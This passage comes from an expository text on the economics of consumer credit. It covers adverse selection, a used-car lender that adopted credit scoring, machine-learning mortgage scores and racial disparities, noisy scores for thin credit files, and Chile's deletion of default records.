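The lender needs 105 and can never collect more than about 91, so it will refuse these applicants even if it knows their risk exactly. In 1981 Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss used effects of this kind, together with adverse selection, to explain credit rationing, in which lenders turn some people away instead of charging them more. In Hendren's account, insurers reject applicants because sick people know things that insurers cannot check. A refused loan is weaker evidence of private information, since the effect of the price on default may be enough to explain the refusal.

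This effect also means that a demand curve based on quoted rates overstates what borrowers expect to repay. Someone who accepts a rate of 30 per cent but has a 20 per cent chance of repaying nothing expects to pay back 104 on a loan of 100, not 130. Einav and Finkelstein explain that researchers therefore have to lower the demand curve before using it to measure welfare. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis made this adjustment in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, their study of the Chinese lending platform where adverse selection had raised interest rates. A similar experiment with randomly assigned credit card offers in the United States also found adverse selection.

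Separating selection from the effect of the price requires randomizing the interest rate twice. In an experiment published in 2009, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman sent 58,000 loan offers at random rates to former customers of a South African lender, then randomly lowered the rate for some of the people who accepted. Any link between the quoted rate and default among borrowers who paid the same rate comes from who chose to borrow, while any link between the rate paid and default among borrowers who accepted the same quote comes from the price. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that the terms of a loan, including a promise of cheaper credit later for people who repaid, affect repayment. They found weaker evidence of selection.

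The amount lent can matter as well as the rate. Dobbie and Skiba (2011), in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied payday loans, small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. The two lenders raised the maximum loan in steps as pay rose, so people with almost the same pay could borrow different amounts. People allowed to borrow another $100 borrowed about $50 more, and each extra $100 borrowed lowered the chance of default by 3.2 to 4.0 percentage points. In the raw data, though, people with larger loans defaulted more often. If a larger loan itself reduces default, the people who choose larger loans must be riskier to begin with, which is adverse selection.

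### A car-loan company starts scoring its customers

Most studies of credit scores measure how well they predict, but Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin studied how a lender used one in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009), a draft of an article published in 2013. They had records from a company that sold used cars on credit to Americans with low incomes or poor credit histories. The average applicant's household earned about $28,000 a year, and almost a third of applicants had no bank account. Interest rates averaged close to 30 per cent, and fewer than 40 per cent of borrowers repaid in full.

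Until June 2001 the company did not look at applicants' credit histories. Dealership staff asked about income, work and debts, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then began buying credit records and feeding them into its own scoring formula. Among loans made in the following year, 50.3 per cent of borrowers in the safest third of applicants repaid in full, compared with 30.5 per cent in the riskiest third. The score was much simpler than current machine-learning models, but a better score might change lending in similar ways.

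The company's rates were already at or close to the legal ceiling in each state, so it could not charge risky customers a higher rate and instead changed the down payment and the choice of car. The riskiest applicants now had to put down as much as $1,500, while the minimum for the safest stayed the same or fell slightly. Safer applicants could also borrow enough to buy newer and more expensive cars.

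Einav and colleagues compared the year 2000 with the twelve months from July 2001, leaving out the months between, when the company used a simple income cut-off. Because the company had no credit histories for the earlier customers, they sorted customers from both periods into low, medium and high risk using income and debts, which the company had recorded throughout both. They estimated how each group's purchases, loans and repayments had changed. The table gives the changes per car sold, with future payments discounted at 10 per cent a year.

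| Change after scoring | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Down payment | +$234 | +$309 |
| Loan payments received | about +$950 | +$1,021 |
| Recovered after default | +$306 | about +$60 |
| Cost of the car to the company | +$431 | +$184 |
| Profit per sale | +$1,059 | +$1,205 |

These gains are large for loans that averaged about $9,000, and they came about differently for high-risk and low-risk applicants. Before scoring, almost a quarter of high-risk applicants bought a car. Afterwards fewer than half as many did, and the default rate among those who bought fell from 70 to 62 per cent. Low-risk applicants bought and defaulted about as often as before, but they took out larger loans.

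The down payment worked because it screened out riskier customers. In related work on the same company, Einav, Levin and colleagues found that raising the minimum by $100 reduced the chance of a purchase by two to three percentage points. More than 40 per cent of buyers paid exactly the minimum, and they were much more likely to default than buyers who put down more. Health insurers lose their healthiest customers when they raise premiums, but this company lost its riskiest customers when it raised the down payment, probably because people with no savings also struggle to keep up the payments.

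The comparison has no control group, and in the later period the company had 12 per cent fewer applicants and the economy slowed. A weaker economy should have made repayment worse, though, and when Einav and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment and house prices, the estimated gains rose to $1,430 for low-risk buyers and $1,277 for high-risk ones. Profits also rose at every dealership, which makes a purely local cause unlikely. Averaged over all high-risk applicants, including those who did not buy, profit fell slightly because the company sold them fewer cars. It rose by $105 after subtracting a further $1,000 per loan, the company's own estimate of its selling, handling and collection costs.

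The company kept much of the benefit instead of passing it on to its safer customers. It spent $431 more on each car it sold them but raised the price by $1,125 and did not lower their interest rate. In the insurance examples, competition passes the gain from better prediction on to customers who turn out to be safe. Here the interest-rate ceiling and the applicants' poor records weakened that competition. High-risk applicants lost a chance to buy a car on credit, but 70 per cent of them had been defaulting, and whether they were worse off without the loan cannot be judged from the company's profits.

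These findings come from observed outcomes. A companion paper, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2011), instead simulated the return to setting terms for each applicant, using an estimated model of demand for the company's loans.

*The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) concludes that scoring reduced the differences in profit between dealerships, although an earlier draft found little sign of this. The published conclusion fits the idea that a score replaces some of what good local managers know about their customers.

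### Mortgages, race and flexible models

To study who gains from the extra accuracy of machine-learning credit scores, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (*Predictably Unequal?*, 2022) compared a simple model with a machine-learning one on American mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. The data included borrowers' race and whether they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. The simple model was a logistic regression, the standard formula in credit scoring, which adds up separate effects as a traditional insurance formula does. The machine-learning model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

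The random forest predicted default more accurately on loans that were not used to train either model. But if both models are right on average, switching to the more accurate one must raise the predicted risk of some borrowers if it lowers that of others. Fuster and colleagues found that predicted risk was less likely to fall for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for White and Asian borrowers.

Machine-learning credit scores may affect racial groups differently for two reasons. A flexible model may describe the relationship between ordinary credit information and default more closely, and this correction may happen to favour one group. Or the model may infer a borrower's race from other information and use it to predict default, although American law forbids lenders to use race directly.

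The first can happen without any inference about race. Suppose 300 borrowers have short, medium or long credit records, 100 of each. A straight-line formula fitted to their defaults gives the predictions in the third column, and a flexible model predicts each default rate correctly. Group A has 100 of the borrowers and group B has 200.

| Credit record | Actual default rate | Straight-line formula | Flexible model | Share of group A | Share of group B |
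|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18% | 16% | 18% | 50% | 25% |
| Medium | 6% | 10% | 6% | 20% | 40% |
| Long | 6% | 4% | 6% | 30% | 35% |

Only borrowers with medium records gain, and they make up 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Group A's average predicted risk rises from 11.2 to 12 per cent, and group B's falls from 9.4 to 9 per cent. Neither model uses group membership, and each gives two people with the same record the same prediction.

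Fuster and colleagues fitted each kind of model with and without race to test whether the random forest's advantage came from inferring race from other variables or from its flexibility. Adding race to the simple model did not reproduce most of the change, so they attribute the change mainly to flexibility. A ban on using race, or close substitutes for it, would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

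Fuster and colleagues predicted defaults using data on real loans, but they simulated the effect on borrowers. They put both prediction models into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market, in which lenders set each borrower's interest rate according to predicted default. In the simulation, machine learning widened the differences in rates both between racial groups and within them, so some Black and Hispanic borrowers would pay less than before and others more. Finer pricing in health insurance similarly mostly moves money between customers.

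Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on the interest rate they were charged. If past lenders charged some people more than their risk justified, those people would have defaulted more often, and a model trained on their records would treat them as riskier. The same problem affects health risk scores fitted to spending under an old policy. The mortgage data also leave out people whose applications failed, much as an insurer's claims records leave out people who went elsewhere.

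### Noisy scores for thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied rejected mortgage applicants as well as approved ones. They linked credit records for 50 million Americans to data on income and on likely race or ethnicity, which they inferred from names and addresses. People denied a mortgage usually still have a credit card or a car loan, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another loan in the two years after applying.

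They measured a score's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A score unrelated to risk gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, this measure was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest.

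A better model might close the gap if it arose because lenders had built their scores mainly for White or richer borrowers. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models, including a logistic regression and two machine-learning methods, on up to 219 facts from the credit records of 364,979 applicants. Neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training made any real difference to the gap.

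Differences in credit records account for about half of the gap in the score's accuracy between minority applicants and others. Accuracy was 0.72 among people with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 among people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file. A serious default also lowers accuracy, because it is hard to tell which people with a past default will default again.

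The rest of the gap is mostly among people who have never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of these people had missed payments to payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday records to their models did not help. They think it is more likely that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which makes their first default harder to predict from past behaviour. That would limit what any model could do with credit records alone, although bank account transactions might reveal unstable earnings sooner.

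Noise matters because a lender should pay less attention to a noisy score and assume that the applicant is closer to average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, if the lender has only a score, its best estimate of someone's creditworthiness is

*w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average,

where *w* is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise.

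Suppose creditworthiness in each of two groups averages 600 points with a standard deviation of 50, and the lender requires an estimate of at least 640. In one group the score's noise also has a standard deviation of 50, so *w* is 0.5. In the other it is 110, or 2.2 times as large, the ratio Blattner and Nelson estimated between minority and other applicants, so *w* is only 0.17. If one person from each group scores 700, their estimates are 650 and 617, and the lender approves the first and refuses the second. Noise hurts good applicants here because the average applicant falls below the threshold, so applicants have to prove that they are better than average. If the average were above the threshold, noise would lead the lender to approve some people it should have refused.

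To estimate how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how often people who only just qualified for a mortgage defaulted. Banks lend more freely shortly before an examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages them to lend throughout their local communities, and the researchers used this pattern to make their estimate. If borrowers who only just qualify default much more often than the average borrower, lenders must be good at telling applicants apart.

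They then simulated a market in which credit scores were equally precise for everyone. The gaps in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people to whom lending would have been efficient all along. The accuracy gap was measured from real defaults, but the change in approvals depends on the model, which assumes that risk and noise follow bell curves and that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are. The model also leaves out interest rates, and a lender that could charge more for uncertainty might approve some of the people it refuses in the model.

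Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy, but their result also bears on selection. A reliable borrower with a thin file knows that they will repay, but the lender cannot see this. A better algorithm does not remove this private information, because the facts that would reveal it are not in the credit record. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on AI and discrimination law, identifies another problem for lenders that refer uncertain cases to their staff. People with incomplete records would face that extra scrutiny more often, which may itself be unlawful discrimination.

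People with thin credit files can also get stuck with them, because being refused loans keeps them from building a repayment history. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis. Borrowing from an expensive lender may not help either. Liberman, Pathania and Paravisini (2017) found that taking out a high-cost loan caused an immediate and permanent fall in the average applicant's credit score, followed by more defaults and more refusals from standard lenders. Applicants whose records were already poor had no change in their scores and no increase in defaults. The damage therefore seems to come from how other lenders interpret the loan, and not only from the cost of repaying it.

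### Deleting records of default

Governments may want to erase bad credit records if those records can cause further defaults. In 2012 Chile ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. Banks then had to treat many people who had defaulted like similar people who had not. The change worked like a ban on pricing by risk, because it made people with clean records look riskier than they were and people who had defaulted look safer.

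In a 2018 study, Andres Liberman and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how much the Chilean reform changed each borrower's predicted risk. They compared the predictions of a model trained with the deleted records and one trained without them. Among people who had not defaulted, predicted risk rose most for poorer borrowers with short credit histories, who, without the records, were the hardest to tell apart from defaulters.

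Liberman and colleagues then compared how people's borrowing changed. Those whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4 per cent less after the deletion, and those whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8 per cent more. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent, because people whose predicted risk rose had been doing most of the borrowing. They fed these measured changes into a model of a market with adverse selection, and estimated that the deletion reduced welfare under several assumptions about how banks set their rates.

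A similar study of American car loans, by contrast, found no sign of adverse selection. Credit bureaus in the United States must remove bankruptcies from people's records after a fixed number of years. Einav and Finkelstein describe a 2022 paper by Jansen and colleagues, who used the resulting change in interest rates to estimate demand and cost curves. Removing the bankruptcies reduced borrowing overall, as in Chile, but the total loss was small compared with the money it moved from borrowers who had never been bankrupt to those who had.

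Both studies find that removing information transfers money to people with bad records, but only one finds that it makes the market work much worse. One difference is that Chile removed the defaults of millions of people at once, while an old bankruptcy may add little to what newer records show about a borrower. A government that wants to give people a second chance therefore probably does less harm by deleting old records than recent ones.

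### Newer scores and newer data

Recent studies of automated lenders still mostly measure accuracy. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited the internal risk score of a financial technology company. Among borrowers charged the same annual rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. The score therefore understated the risk of Black borrowers and overstated that of women. When the researchers rebuilt the score to include race and gender, its predictions matched the actual default rates in every group.

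This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding that using race hardly improved a score, because the two studies measured different things. Blattner and Nelson measured how well a score ranks people, and a score can rank people well while being too optimistic about everyone in one group. Their simulations also showed that noise alone can produce this kind of error if groups differ in their underlying risk. In the formula above, two people with the same score should get different estimates if their groups have different averages, but a score that ignores the group gives them the same estimate.

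The mispricing exposes the lender to the winner's curse, because a rival with better prices could win the overcharged customers. The audit did not measure whether this happened. Its estimate of the effects of switching to the rebuilt score is a prediction, and American law would prevent the lender from using race anyway.

Lenders in poorer countries often have no credit records and turn to data from mobile phones. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study based on fieldwork in Nairobi, reports default rates as high as 40 per cent on digital loans in Kenya. At that rate, a lender that recovered nothing from defaulters would have to charge the other borrowers 67 per cent of the loan just to get its money back. Few people who expected to repay would accept that if they had a cheaper choice. Lenders have responded by collecting more data on how people spend and borrow. One lender without local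 records trained its model on data from another country in the region.

Such a model may rank applicants well and still fail to reduce adverse selection, because people who accept a loan at a high rate can differ from the applicants it was trained on in ways that phone data do not show. Testing this requires randomly offering different rates to applicants with the same score, as the Chinese platform did. Neither the Kenyan fieldwork nor the fintech audit did this.

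More data may not make the predictions much better. The Kenyan study cites research on a leading telephone company in Rwanda, in which a score based only on customers' airtime purchases performed about as well as one that used far more of their personal data. A lender in that position could collect less data about its customers with little loss of accuracy.
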